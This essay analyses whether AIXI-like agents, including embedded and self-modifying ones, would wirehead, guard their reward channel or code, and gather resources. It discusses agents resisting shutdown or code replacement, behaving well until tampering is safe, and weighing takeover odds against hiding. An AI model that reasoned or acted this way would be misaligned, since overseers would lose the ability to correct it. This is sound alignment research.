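# Do embedded versions of AIXI still seize their own reward?

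## What is the reward-seizure argument, and what does it assume about the agent?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a formal standard for artificial general intelligence. Nobody can build it, because its exact choices are uncomputable, meaning that no ordinary program could work them all out, however long it ran. Theorists use it because the definition is precise enough for them to argue from equations, rather than from intuition alone, about what an extremely capable agent would do.

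AIXI is a reinforcement learner, so it acts to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers choose the reward to represent something they want, such as a won game or a satisfied user. But a physical process has to deliver the reward, and an agent that can reach that process could raise the reward by tampering with the process instead of doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading. According to the reward-seizure argument, a capable enough agent of AIXI's type would wirehead, protect its control of the reward from anyone who might interfere, and take the resources it needs to do so.

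The reward-seizure argument originally concerned an agent outside its environment, like a player outside a video game. Real machines are embedded agents, which means their code, memory and computation are part of the environment, and events there can change them. Few papers address whether embedded versions of AIXI would still seize their reward, and the answer depends on details of the original agent that informal accounts tend to omit.

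### How AIXI chooses an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, which exchange symbols on two shared tapes. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes back a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The percept consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every history of actions and percepts. The agent lives for *m* cycles, a large but finite number, because an endless sum of rewards might have no definite value. The reward comes from the environment because people will be part of it and want to tell the agent "what is good and what is wrong".

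If the agent knew which environment it faced, unlimited computing power would make its problem trivial, since it could check every policy and keep the best. AIXI does not know. It spreads its belief over all computable environments and plans against the whole spread. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

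The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Each *q* is a program that serves as a candidate model of the entire world outside the agent. Given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it prints observations *o* and rewards *r*. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches both the history so far and the future under consideration. Each program has a length of ℓ(*q*) bits and a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor. The formula omits the constant that would turn the weights into probabilities because that constant does not affect which action scores highest.

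The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" represents the assumption that the agent will then take the best available action. "Arg max" returns the best action, while "max" returns its value. Computer scientists call this pattern expectimax.

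For example, suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0; under the longer one, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and presses left. If the reward is 0, the shorter program no longer matches the history, so it drops out of the sum and AIXI presses right from then on. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that mispredict, without a separate learning procedure.

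The reward-seizure argument depends on the reward arriving as part of AIXI's percept. AIXI's formula adds up the rewards regardless of what produced them, and it has no term for the game, the user or the designers' purpose.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. Demski and Garrabrant use "dualistic" in the same sense. This separation protects only the agent's own workings. The camera, the wire and the person at the keyboard are part of the environment *q*, where the agent's actions can reach them. AIXI's reward channel is in the world even though AIXI is not, so the seizure argument can be made about an agent that isn't embedded.

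### Three predictions in one conclusion

"AIXI would seize its reward" combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is wireheading, in the sense given above. The second is channel protection, which means that once the agent controls the reward signal, it acts to stop anyone or anything from interrupting or resetting it. The third is resource gathering, which means that the agent acquires energy, materials and influence to protect the signal.

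*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes an example of wireheading alone. An agent seeks reward on a grid of tiles, one of which lets it alter its sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the software allows, roughly 10¹⁶. For a reward maximiser, that tile is better than anything else on the grid. The demo has no bearing on the rest of the conclusion, because nobody in the grid can undo the change and the agent has no means of guarding it.

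### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the wireheading prediction a mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's inputs. Each action combines an ordinary move in the inner environment with a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the inner environment's output and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the output unchanged. The box represents any shortcut that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, "such as reprogramming the hardware that metes out its reward".

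Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that programs the box to overwrite the reward can collect 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 1 that a reinforcement learner like AIXI will do this. Their argument compares two averages, using *P* for the probability that the agent assigns to the box being there and *r* for the reward per step that it expects without using the box.

If the box exists, an agent that uses it earns a reward of 1. If there is no box, the agent's reward is unknown but can't be less than 0. Its average reward is therefore at least *P*.

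If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns *r* where the box exists and at most 1 where it does not, so its average reward is at most *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*).

Using the box must be better once the lowest value for using it exceeds the highest value for abstaining:

$$P > P r + 1 - P \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; P\,(2 - r) > 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work switches by the time *P* passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 switches by the time *P* passes 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The more reward the agent expects from honest work, the surer it has to be before it switches, and an agent that already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step has no reason to switch.

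These thresholds are upper bounds. Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. It may well switch much earlier, because the derivation assumes the worst case for using the box, in which a failed attempt earns nothing and abstaining in a world without the box earns the maximum reward.

The same definitions allow a more even comparison. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of *r* whether or not a box exists, and that trying to program a box that is not there lowers the agent's reward by *c* per step. Using the box is then worth *P* + (1 − *P*)(*r* − *c*), against *r* for abstaining, so using it is better when *P* exceeds *c*/(1 − *r* + *c*). With *c* = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.09 for the agent earning 0.5 and to 0.33 for the agent earning 0.9. If *c* is zero, any positive probability is enough. This case is close to Ring and Orseau's set-up, where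 the agent submits the program for the box along with its ordinary move, not in place of it.

The result is solid under its assumptions, which are narrow. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough for *P* to have risen as high as the argument needs. They also assume that the agent is immortal, and they note that such agents have nothing to lose by using the box, since no one can take it away or alter them. Statement 1 therefore supports wireheading but does not address whether the agent would protect its reward channel.

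However, a reward maximiser needs to overwrite only the reward and can let the rest of each observation through. Ring and Orseau point out that it keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. A wireheaded AIXI could therefore go on watching for threats.

### From controlling the signal to guarding it

The main source on channel protection and resource gathering is Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". Michael Cohen explained the reasoning step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

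The thought experiment generously assumes that the designers have a magic box displaying a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent then has to work out what its reward depends on. It could be the number on the box, as the designers intended, or the number that reaches the camera. Cohen calls these hypotheses the distal (far from the agent) and proximal (near the agent) models. As long as nobody has come between the camera and the box, both models fit every reward the agent has received.

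Six assumptions carry the argument from there:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well it must spend the early rounds guessing what earns points.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
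3. The agent has no large built-in bias against the sensor hypothesis.
4. An experiment to tell the hypotheses apart costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking control of the reward process probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 and 3 lead the agent to take both hypotheses seriously, and 2 and 4 lead it to test them. It could do this simply by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives 1. AIXI then immediately and permanently drops from its sum every program on which reward equals the number on the box, because those programs printed 0.4 where the history has 1. No experiment can rule out the other hypothesis, because whatever reaches the agent is by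 definition what came down the last stretch of the channel.

Some hybrid hypotheses survive the test, such as the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box unless a paper covers it, in which case reward is the number on the paper. But an agent acting on that hypothesis would also cover the camera with a paper. A program that leads the agent to do what the designers intended has to treat the episode as an exception that will never yield reward again, and encoding that exception takes extra bits.

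To fix this, one of the podcast's hosts suggested staging some cover-ups during training and signaling to the agent, perhaps with a button, that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the sensor hypothesis would change only slightly, to "what the camera reads while nobody is pressing the button". Designers might add such exceptions until the hypothesis became too long for the agent to consider, but he left open whether that could work.

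Assumptions 1 and 2 hold for AIXI by construction, since its candidate hypotheses include every computable world and it plans optimally against them. Assumption 3 depends on program lengths, and Cohen concedes that it has exceptions. For an agent that has only ever played chess, a program that rewards winning is far shorter than one that models Earth and a computer simulating a chess board. If an agent must model cameras, computers and people anyway, the sensor hypothesis adds little to the program's length.

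How much the extra length matters depends on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose the sensor program is 20 bits longer than its rival, which gives it about a millionth of the weight. Suppose also that the agent earns 0.9 per step honestly, that testing the sensor program means losing one step's reward, and that success would add 0.1 to every remaining step. The expected gain from testing is then about a ten-millionth of a reward unit per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than about nine million steps left. Each additional bit doubles that number. Cohen gives a similar example, in which an agent considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares about only five more rewards, so it should not test which is true. Such short-sighted agents are his main example of a case where assumption 4 fails.

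A toy example of Hutter's shows another weakness in Assumption 4. The agent's first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and no policy chosen in advance does well in both possible worlds. Tampering with a reward channel could be a similar choice if the operators respond by switching the rewards off permanently. Suppose the agent currently receives average reward *r*, and gives the sensor hypothesis probability *s* and the trap hypothesis probability *t*. Over a long life, the experiment is worth trying when *s*(1 − *r*) exceeds *t*·*r*. An agent receiving 0.5 must think the sensor hypothesis more likely than the trap, and an agent receiving 0.9 must think it more than nine times as likely. So even the unembedded AIXI wireheads only under some beliefs, and one that already receives high reward and suspects a trap may leave the camera alone until it has a safer way to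 check.

Cohen and Hutter had earlier designed a pessimistic agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares two world-models, one in which reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford and one in which it is the operators' satisfaction. A pure Bayesian agent such as AIXI weighs both models by their probability and gains by experimenting with the keyboard. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each action by whichever plausible model predicts the least reward, so it leaves the keyboard alone because tampering would not satisfy the operators.

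**Protection.** Once the agent acts on the sensor hypothesis, its best outcome is a camera that reads 1 for the rest of its life, and the remaining danger is interference. Because AIXI maximizes the sum of its rewards, it has more reason to prevent interference the longer it expects to live. Suppose that in each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people restore the channel and that the reward is 0 ever after. An agent with 10,000 steps left can expect to collect about 1,000. Cutting the risk to one in ten thousand raises that to about 6,300, so the agent would give up thousands of steps' worth of reward to get the safer arrangement. With five steps left, the same improvement is worth less than a hundredth of one reward, so the agent would not give up even one step's reward for it.

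When asked why the agent would not simply set its own reward memory to the maximum, Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so the hack alone is not a good long-term plan under any world-model. The agent would need to combine the hack with a defence against shutdown. The same reasoning explains why a wireheading agent might behave well for a long time before hacking its reward.

**Resources.** People stop adding precautions when the benefit no longer justifies the effort or resources. AIXI's formula penalises nothing except lost reward. If an agent can raise its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, Cohen says, it will take the actions that do so. For an agent with a billion steps ahead of it, that change is worth about 900 units of reward if failure would mean losing all its future reward. His examples of precautions include defences against comets.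 The agent therefore finds it worthwhile to use all the energy it can get to fortify its reward process, while people would like some of that energy for growing food. The University of Oxford's public summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, also describes the conclusion as a competition for energy that people would lose. This step depends on assumptions 5 and 6, which are claims about the world and about relative ability. AIXI's definition doesn't imply that the world offers a route to such control.

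Resource gathering is weak evidence that an agent has wireheaded, because an agent might gather resources without wireheading. Cohen allows that an agent convinced of the intended hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the number on the box high. He counts this as good behaviour if the magic box is truthful, but it would be harder to be so relaxed about a less perfect measure.

The hosts also raise with Cohen an objection associated with the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that a trained agent does not aim at reward. Training uses reward to select some behaviours over others, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the resulting agent need not have any interest in reward as such. Cohen answers that an agent which must work out its task on the fly, as in the series of video games, has to treat some observations as evidence of success and pursue them, and that it can then tamper with those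 observations. The dispute matters a good deal for neural networks but does not apply to AIXI, which has no training phase and whose formula maximises the reward sum outright.

### What the argument takes for granted about the agent

In both Ring and Orseau's box example and Cohen's camera example, the reward process is inside the world but the agent's own machinery is outside it. An embedded agent's machinery is also inside the world, so six idealisations must be dropped, each corresponding to a specific part of AIXI's formula.

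| Idealisation | What it amounts to in AIXI |
|---|---|
| Fixed code | Every later step carries a "max": the agent plans as if it will always go on maximising |
| Trustworthy memory | Programs must match the recorded history exactly, so the record has to be true |
| Actions executed as chosen | The actions reach the world-program *q* unaltered |
| No death | At every step up to *m* there is still an agent there to choose |
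| No equal in the world | Every *q* is computable, and AIXI is not |
| Unlimited computation | The sums run over all programs and all possible futures |

The wireheading argument mainly assumes that the agent's memory is reliable and that its actions are carried out faithfully. The paper-and-camera test settles the matter only if the agent can rely on its record of which reward came when. On the podcast, a host asked whether the agent could just erase its memory of all the times it had scored below the maximum. Cohen replied that no world-model consistent with the past data would make this a reward-maximising act. His reply is correct if the past data are safe, but the host was asking about an agent that could erase them.

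Faulty execution weakens the argument less. If the program for the delusion box takes effect only a fraction *g* of the time, and the agent receives the ordinary reward otherwise, Ring and Orseau's comparison gives a confidence threshold of 1/(1 + *g*(1 − *r*)). For *r* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.71, compared with 0.67 under perfect execution, so the agent needs only a little more confidence before it uses the box.

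Protecting the channel depends more heavily on the assumption that the agent is permanent. The value of guarding the camera builds up over thousands of steps, and AIXI counts all of them because it assumes it will still be there, unchanged. If the agent's code can be rewritten, the incentive could shift from protecting the camera to protecting the agent itself. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box and rewritable code behaves like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged.

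Dropping the no-death idealisation complicates protection in another way. AIXI can represent a cut wire, since a world-program can print zeros from some point on. The mathematics also allows for a world that stops sending percepts; Wyeth and Hutter note that the probabilities may sum to less than one because an interaction can end. But no world-program can describe a world that continues after the agent's hardware is crushed and some other process issues its actions, which is known as the anvil problem. Cohen said the agent would not take its own computer apart because it would worry about losing its ability to act effectively. AIXI as Hutter defined it has no such worry, so it would guard the camera but has no reason under its formula to guard the computer.

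The resource-gathering argument relies on the agent being more capable than everything else in its world. AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself incomputable, so it never expects to meet an equal, and assumption 6 follows almost automatically. If the world contains an equal, the contest may have no winner. Cohen thinks two comparably advanced agents would cooperate to secure both their rewards and leave people out, since a defence against comets would serve both agents equally. This is a plausible guess about bargaining, but he doesn't prove it. Testing it requires a formal agent that can reason about its equals. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, were designed to make such agents possible.

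Limited computing power could undermine the argument for reward tampering as well as the argument for resource gathering. An agent with unlimited computation finds a winning plan whenever one exists, so assumption 5 is enough. A weaker agent may know that the sensor hypothesis is true but see no way to keep control of the channel after tampering. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to such an agent, because it would be shut off as soon as it did anything suspicious, making tampering a poor way to earn reward over the long run.

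## Does an agent whose code can be rewritten still take over its reward?

In two 2011 papers, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped AIXI's fixed code but kept its unlimited computation. Both papers appeared in that year's conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) sets up the model that the delusion-box paper also uses. Orseau told Muehlhauser, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and that future AI systems will probably face a huge number of attempts to modify them.

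### Code in the world, an oracle outside it

The model splits the agent into code, which is stored in the world as ordinary text, and an oracle outside the world that runs it. The oracle finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one, but unlike a reflective oracle, it supplies only speed. At each step, it runs the current code with the history as input and returns an action. Since the agent never runs short of computation, any change in its behaviour must come from its code being open to modification.

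The two papers expose the code by degrees. At first only the agent can rewrite it. Then the environment can read it. In the delusion-box paper the environment can write to it as well, so the agent proposes its next code and the environment decides what the next code actually is. The agent starts out with a program that picks the action *a* with the highest value, where

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t\big(h',\,c(h')\big)\Big], \qquad h' = hao$$

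Here *h* is the history so far and ρ is the agent's belief about what comes next. Each percept *o* now has two parts, an ordinary observation *o″* and the code *c* that the environment has left in place. For a reinforcement learner, the utility *u* is the latest reward. The weight *w* is 1 for steps within the agent's planning horizon and 0 beyond it.

The important term is *c*(*h′*), the action that the code in place at that time will take. AIXI's formula has a "max" there, whereas the modified agent works out what its successor will do, whatever that successor is.

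Suppose an agent has ten steps left and earns 0.9 per step by pressing a button. Once, it can instead make a move that earns 1, but there is then a 50% chance that a fault replaces its code with code that never presses anything and earns nothing. An agent that kept AIXI's "max" would count on pressing the button for the remaining nine steps, so it would value the move at 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 and prefer it to the 9.0 from pressing the button throughout. By the formula above, the move is worth only 1 + 4.05 = 5.05, so the agent keeps pressing the button. Orseau and Ring call agents of this kind mortal.

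The agent also scores every future by its current utility function, even a future in which different code is running. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt (2016) concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent scores futures this way and anticipates the effects of the change. This matters most when the agent can rewrite the utility function itself.

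### The offer to become a simpleton

As long as only the agent has access to its code, it gains nothing from being able to rewrite it. If some other program would earn more, the agent can work out what that program would do and do the same without rewriting itself. Orseau and Ring conclude that such an agent is optimal by its own standards and may never need to change its code.

Imitation stops working once the environment can read the code, because the environment can then reward the agent for its code itself. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a dilemma they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone". There is a small chance that it will go wrong. In the formal version, one of the worlds the agent considers possible gives it a permanent payoff if it replaces its code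 with a program that always takes the same action. Orseau and Ring adjust the payoff to what each agent maximises.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward received from the environment | Yes, once it is confident enough that the offer is genuine |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, for some goals |
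| Prediction-seeker | Number of correct predictions of its next observation | Yes if it already knows its world; unclear if it has to learn |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out as many candidate worlds as it can | Yes |
| Survival agent | Number of steps on which its original code is in place | Never |

For the reinforcement learner, Orseau and Ring reach the same threshold as for the delusion box, 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is now the reward per step that the agent expects without the operation. This is again an upper bound, but the more even comparison gives a different result here, because a failed attempt to program a delusion box loses the agent little reward, while a failed operation leaves it a simpleton permanently. If the simpleton earns nothing when the offer is false, and the intact agent earns *r* either way, accepting is better only when the agent's confidence that the offer is true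 exceeds *r*. An agent earning 0.9 per step therefore needs more than 90% confidence to accept, compared with 33% in the earlier example of the box.

The goal-seeker accepts self-modification when it can't reach its goal any other way. As its other attempts fail, most of the remaining probability shifts to worlds in which only self-modification works. The knowledge-seeker accepts for a similar reason. It is offered a world that produces dull observations before the modification and rich, complex ones after it, and eventually it has nothing else left to learn.

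The learning prediction-seeker's choice is harder to determine. It makes only a limited number of mistakes whether or not it accepts the offer, and by the time it understands the offer, it may already predict well. The offer cannot be made to the survival agent without contradiction, because that agent's utility falls to zero only when its code changes.

The offer also undermines the usual test of a learning agent, which compares it with an informed agent that follows the same history. If a learner turned itself into a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent would have to do the same, and the learner would then never make a mistake by comparison. Orseau and Ring instead use an informal rule that holds the agent responsible for every later mistake an unmodified agent would have avoided. By that rule, no reinforcement learner is optimal in every world, because one that always refuses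 does worse when the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may be accepting a trap. They found no replacement test without problems.

Theorists can also rule the dilemma out by assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) still lets an action include the agent's next program, but assumes that beliefs and utility do not depend on modifications. That assumption fails in a world that rewards the agent for having particular code.

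### Why the reward learner comes to resemble a survivor

In Statement 6, the main result of the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau argue that a reward learner with a delusion box and rewritable code is equivalent to the survival agent. This may be surprising, because the reward learner will become a stone for enough reward, while the survival agent refuses however much it is offered.

The argument uses a special case in which the agent's code can be only one of two programs, the original reward learner or a simpleton that always makes the same move, sets the box to output 0, and proposes itself as the next code. The agent already knows which world it is in. The full output of the inner environment, including the true reward, still reaches the agent in the information part of its observation, so it can falsify the reward without losing any information.

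From there the argument takes three steps:

1. While the original code is in place, the agent sets the box to output a reward of 1, the maximum. An agent that received less would not be acting optimally.
2. If the original code is gone, the simpleton has replaced it, and the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 on exactly those steps that follow a step with the original code in place. Total reward equals the number of such steps, which is what the survival agent maximises.

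Under this statement, the agent still wireheads, but everything it then does in the inner environment serves to protect its code from being lost. The agent in the original delusion-box argument had no such motive because it had nothing to lose.

### How much depends on the special case

Ring and Orseau's abstract states the result as holding "under reasonable circumstances". Each of the conditions can be relaxed using their own definitions.

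Whether the agent keeps its code depends on how much reward the replacement code would receive, which is why the two papers do not conflict. Suppose the simpleton received a constant reward *s* per step instead of 0. Over *N* steps, with the original code in place for *n* of them, total reward would be *n* + *s*(*N* − *n*), or *sN* + (1 − *s*)*n*. For any *s* below 1, the agent still does best by making *n* as large as possible, so the equivalence does not require *s* to be 0. At *s* = 1, the agent is indifferent to which code is running. In the simpleton offer, the replacement receives 1 and the original receives less, so the agent gives up its code.

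Even a wireheaded agent could be persuaded to give up its code in exchange for guaranteed reward. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand risk per step that the earlier agent faced is now the risk that someone replaces its code for good. The agent can expect about 1,000 reward from its last 10,000 steps, while a genuine guarantee of maximum reward for life is worth 10,000. If a false offer yields nothing, the agent should accept whenever it is more than about 10% confident that the offer is genuine. The reward learner guards its code only because the code earns reward, whereas the survival agent would still refuse.

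Statement 6 also depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the simpleton's constant 0 would be the highest possible reward, and the reward learner would have no reason to avoid becoming a simpleton. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) similarly found, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that shifting the reward scale can turn an AIXI-like agent from suicidal to self-preserving.

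Allowing more than two programs weakens the result further. In a world without threats, a stripped-down program that only sets the box to 1 at every step earns as much as the original, so the reward learner would not mind being replaced by it, while the survival agent would. In a dangerous world the reward learner would prefer code that can defend itself, but any competent defender that kept the box at 1 would be good enough.

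Ring and Orseau also assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment cannot see the program that the agent sends to the box, but human operators might see it. Suppose the operators would notice a falsified reward and replace the agent's code after 100 steps, and that the agent has 10,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step honestly. Using the box at once would earn 1 per step for 100 steps, a total of 100, while honest work would earn 5,000, so the agent works honestly at least until the end is near. The original code can then be in place while the reward is well below 1, and the equivalence fails. Exposed code gives the operators a way to deter tampering that they did not have with AIXI, provided that they can spot the tampering and still reach the code.

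Wireheading would blind the agent if it could not see the world's true output while the box was on. Other agents in the paper face this problem, because the goal-seeker has to replace its observations with ones that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeker with ones it can predict. Both also need to know about approaching danger. Ring and Orseau call the predictor's position a "cruel dilemma", since learning about the world prolongs its life but causes prediction errors. A reward learner with the same problem would probably switch the box off from time to time to look. If looking one step in ten, at a true reward of 0.5, cut its risk of destruction from one in a thousand per step to one in ten thousand, an agent with 10,000 steps left could expect a total reward of about 6,000 instead of 1,000.

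Under Ring and Orseau's conditions, the best reward learner also survives as well as any agent can. The reverse does not hold, because a survival agent that never tampers with its reward survives just as long but earns less. Ring and Orseau expect the survival agent to avoid the box's interference in most worlds, because it has no use for false information.

### A survivor that stops looking

Statement 6 covers an agent that already knows its world. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and match the survivor in the limit. They do not prove this, and their Statement 5 gives some reason for doubt.

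Statement 5 concerns a survival agent that has to learn. In one possible world, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this world enough probability, it never tries action 0 again. The real world may stop behaving this way after the agent's last try of action 0, but the agent will never find out. Ring and Orseau note that it may miss information relevant to its survival, such as a threat that only action 0 would have revealed.

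A reward learner that treats losing its code as losing all future reward has the same reason to stop exploring. Two learners that stopped exploring at different times could settle into permanently different habits, so it is a conjecture that they agree in the limit. Early caution might also keep a reward learner from ever finding the delusion box, and then it would not wirehead.

### Guarding code without taking over the world

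AIXI had only its reward channel to guard. In Ring and Orseau's model, the box runs whatever program the agent sends, so the reward signal is safe as long as the agent's code is, and the agent puts all its defensive effort into the code. A real channel could fail separately, and then the agent would have to guard both, with its effort depending on which is weaker. For example, an agent with 10,000 steps left, a 1-in-1,000 risk per step to its code and a 1-in-10,000 risk per step to its channel can expect about 910 rewards. Making the channel perfectly safe would raise that to about 1,000, and doing the same for the code would raise it to about 6,300.

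A wireheaded agent can also defend itself without losing reward, because the box gives it a reward of 1 whatever it does in the inner environment. It can therefore use all its ordinary actions to keep itself intact. This strengthens the case that the agent will protect itself, but does not settle how it will do so.

Neither 2011 paper derives large-scale resource gathering. In the closest passage, Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might look for a "safe state" in which it could use the box undisturbed for long enough. It could get there by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating with its environment. The reward learner's formula doesn't rule out these options either.

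Which option gives the agent the most reward depends on the odds and on the horizon. Suppose that hiding leaves the agent a one-in-ten-thousand chance per step of losing its code. A successful takeover would cut this to one in a million, and a failed attempt would lose the agent all its future reward. With 1,000 steps left, the takeover is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below about 5%. With 10,000 steps left, the agent can tolerate a failure chance of about 36%. A short-sighted or weak agent therefore hides, while a far-sighted agent that is stronger than everyone around it has the reasons for fortifying itself that Cohen gives for AIXI. Those reasons still hold when the code can be rewritten, but the agent has more to lose by acting on them too early.

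### The agent that does not want the box

Ring and Orseau found that only one of their four agents, the knowledge-seeker, does not settle down with the delusion box. It tries to minimise the total weight of the worlds that still fit its history, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the candidate worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 0.3 and the true world has a weight of 0.001. While the box feeds the agent text that the agent wrote itself, all of those delusion-box worlds fit what it sees, so the remaining weight can't fall below 0.3. Looking at the real output can bring it down towards 0.001. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude in Statement 4 that the fully informed knowledge-seeker avoids consistent use of the box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent cannot introduce new knowledge into the world, because it already knows what it would introduce.

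The knowledge-seeking agent does not become an agent that only tries to survive, either. Ring and Orseau argue this in Statement 7 with a simpler relative, an agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. Once modified, it receives only a predictable 0, so it needs its code intact to score, but it also has to find something surprising. It would protect its code without wireheading, which shows that an agent can do one part of reward seizure without the other. Avoiding the delusion box does not make it safe, because nothing in its formula limits the energy or equipment it might take for its experiments.

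The knowledge-seeker has other weaknesses. Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that it explores optimally in the long run for a class of horizons, but the proof covers only deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, Orseau told Muehlhauser, the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which "one could well consider" self-delusion. Orseau was then finishing a version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that would avoid this. In the companion paper, the knowledge-seeker also accepts the simpleton offer when becoming a simpleton is the only way left to see anything new.

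Agents with goals other than knowledge can also avoid the delusion box. In response to Ring and Orseau, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw inputs, and gives two examples of agents that avoid self-delusion this way. Designers must specify in advance what the agent should recognise in its model, so the method works only where they can make valid assumptions about the world.

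## What can an agent inside its environment tamper with, and which goals lead it to?

The delusion box represents every shortcut to reward at once. A real machine has several parts between the world and the reward, and an agent may have good reason to tamper with one part and none to tamper with another. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) examined these parts one by one, starting from AIXI and moving its components into the environment, where the agent's actions could affect them. They call the resulting agents partially embedded because they keep the clear input and output channels that a fully embedded agent lacks.

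### Six parts to tamper with

Majha and colleagues draw each agent as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The designers want the agent's action to affect the state of the world. Every other arrow from the action to a component is a route for tampering, and the graphs contain six such arrows.

A cleaning robot has all six components. The reward signal is the number the robot receives, and the reward function is the program that computes it. The observation is the camera data, and the observation function is the process that turns the scene into data. The belief is the robot's current estimate of how clean the room is, and the belief-update rule is the routine that revises it after each observation.

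In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain how to use such a graph to analyze incentives. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with a component only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that component to the reward. If every chain from the component to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, its only reason to tamper with the component is to get better information. The graph can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

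| Component | Tampering can raise the reward if | The graph rules this out if |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | the agent maximises the signal | the agent scores the future without using the signal |
| Reward function | the agent maximises the signal and can reach the program that computes it | the agent scores the future with the function it has now |
| Observation | the reward function takes the observation as input | the reward function takes the true state of the world as input |
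| Observation function | the reward function takes the observation as input | the reward function takes the true state of the world as input |
| Belief | the reward function takes the stored belief as input | the reward function takes observations or the true state as input |
| Belief-update rule | the reward function takes the stored belief as input | the reward function takes observations or the true state as input |

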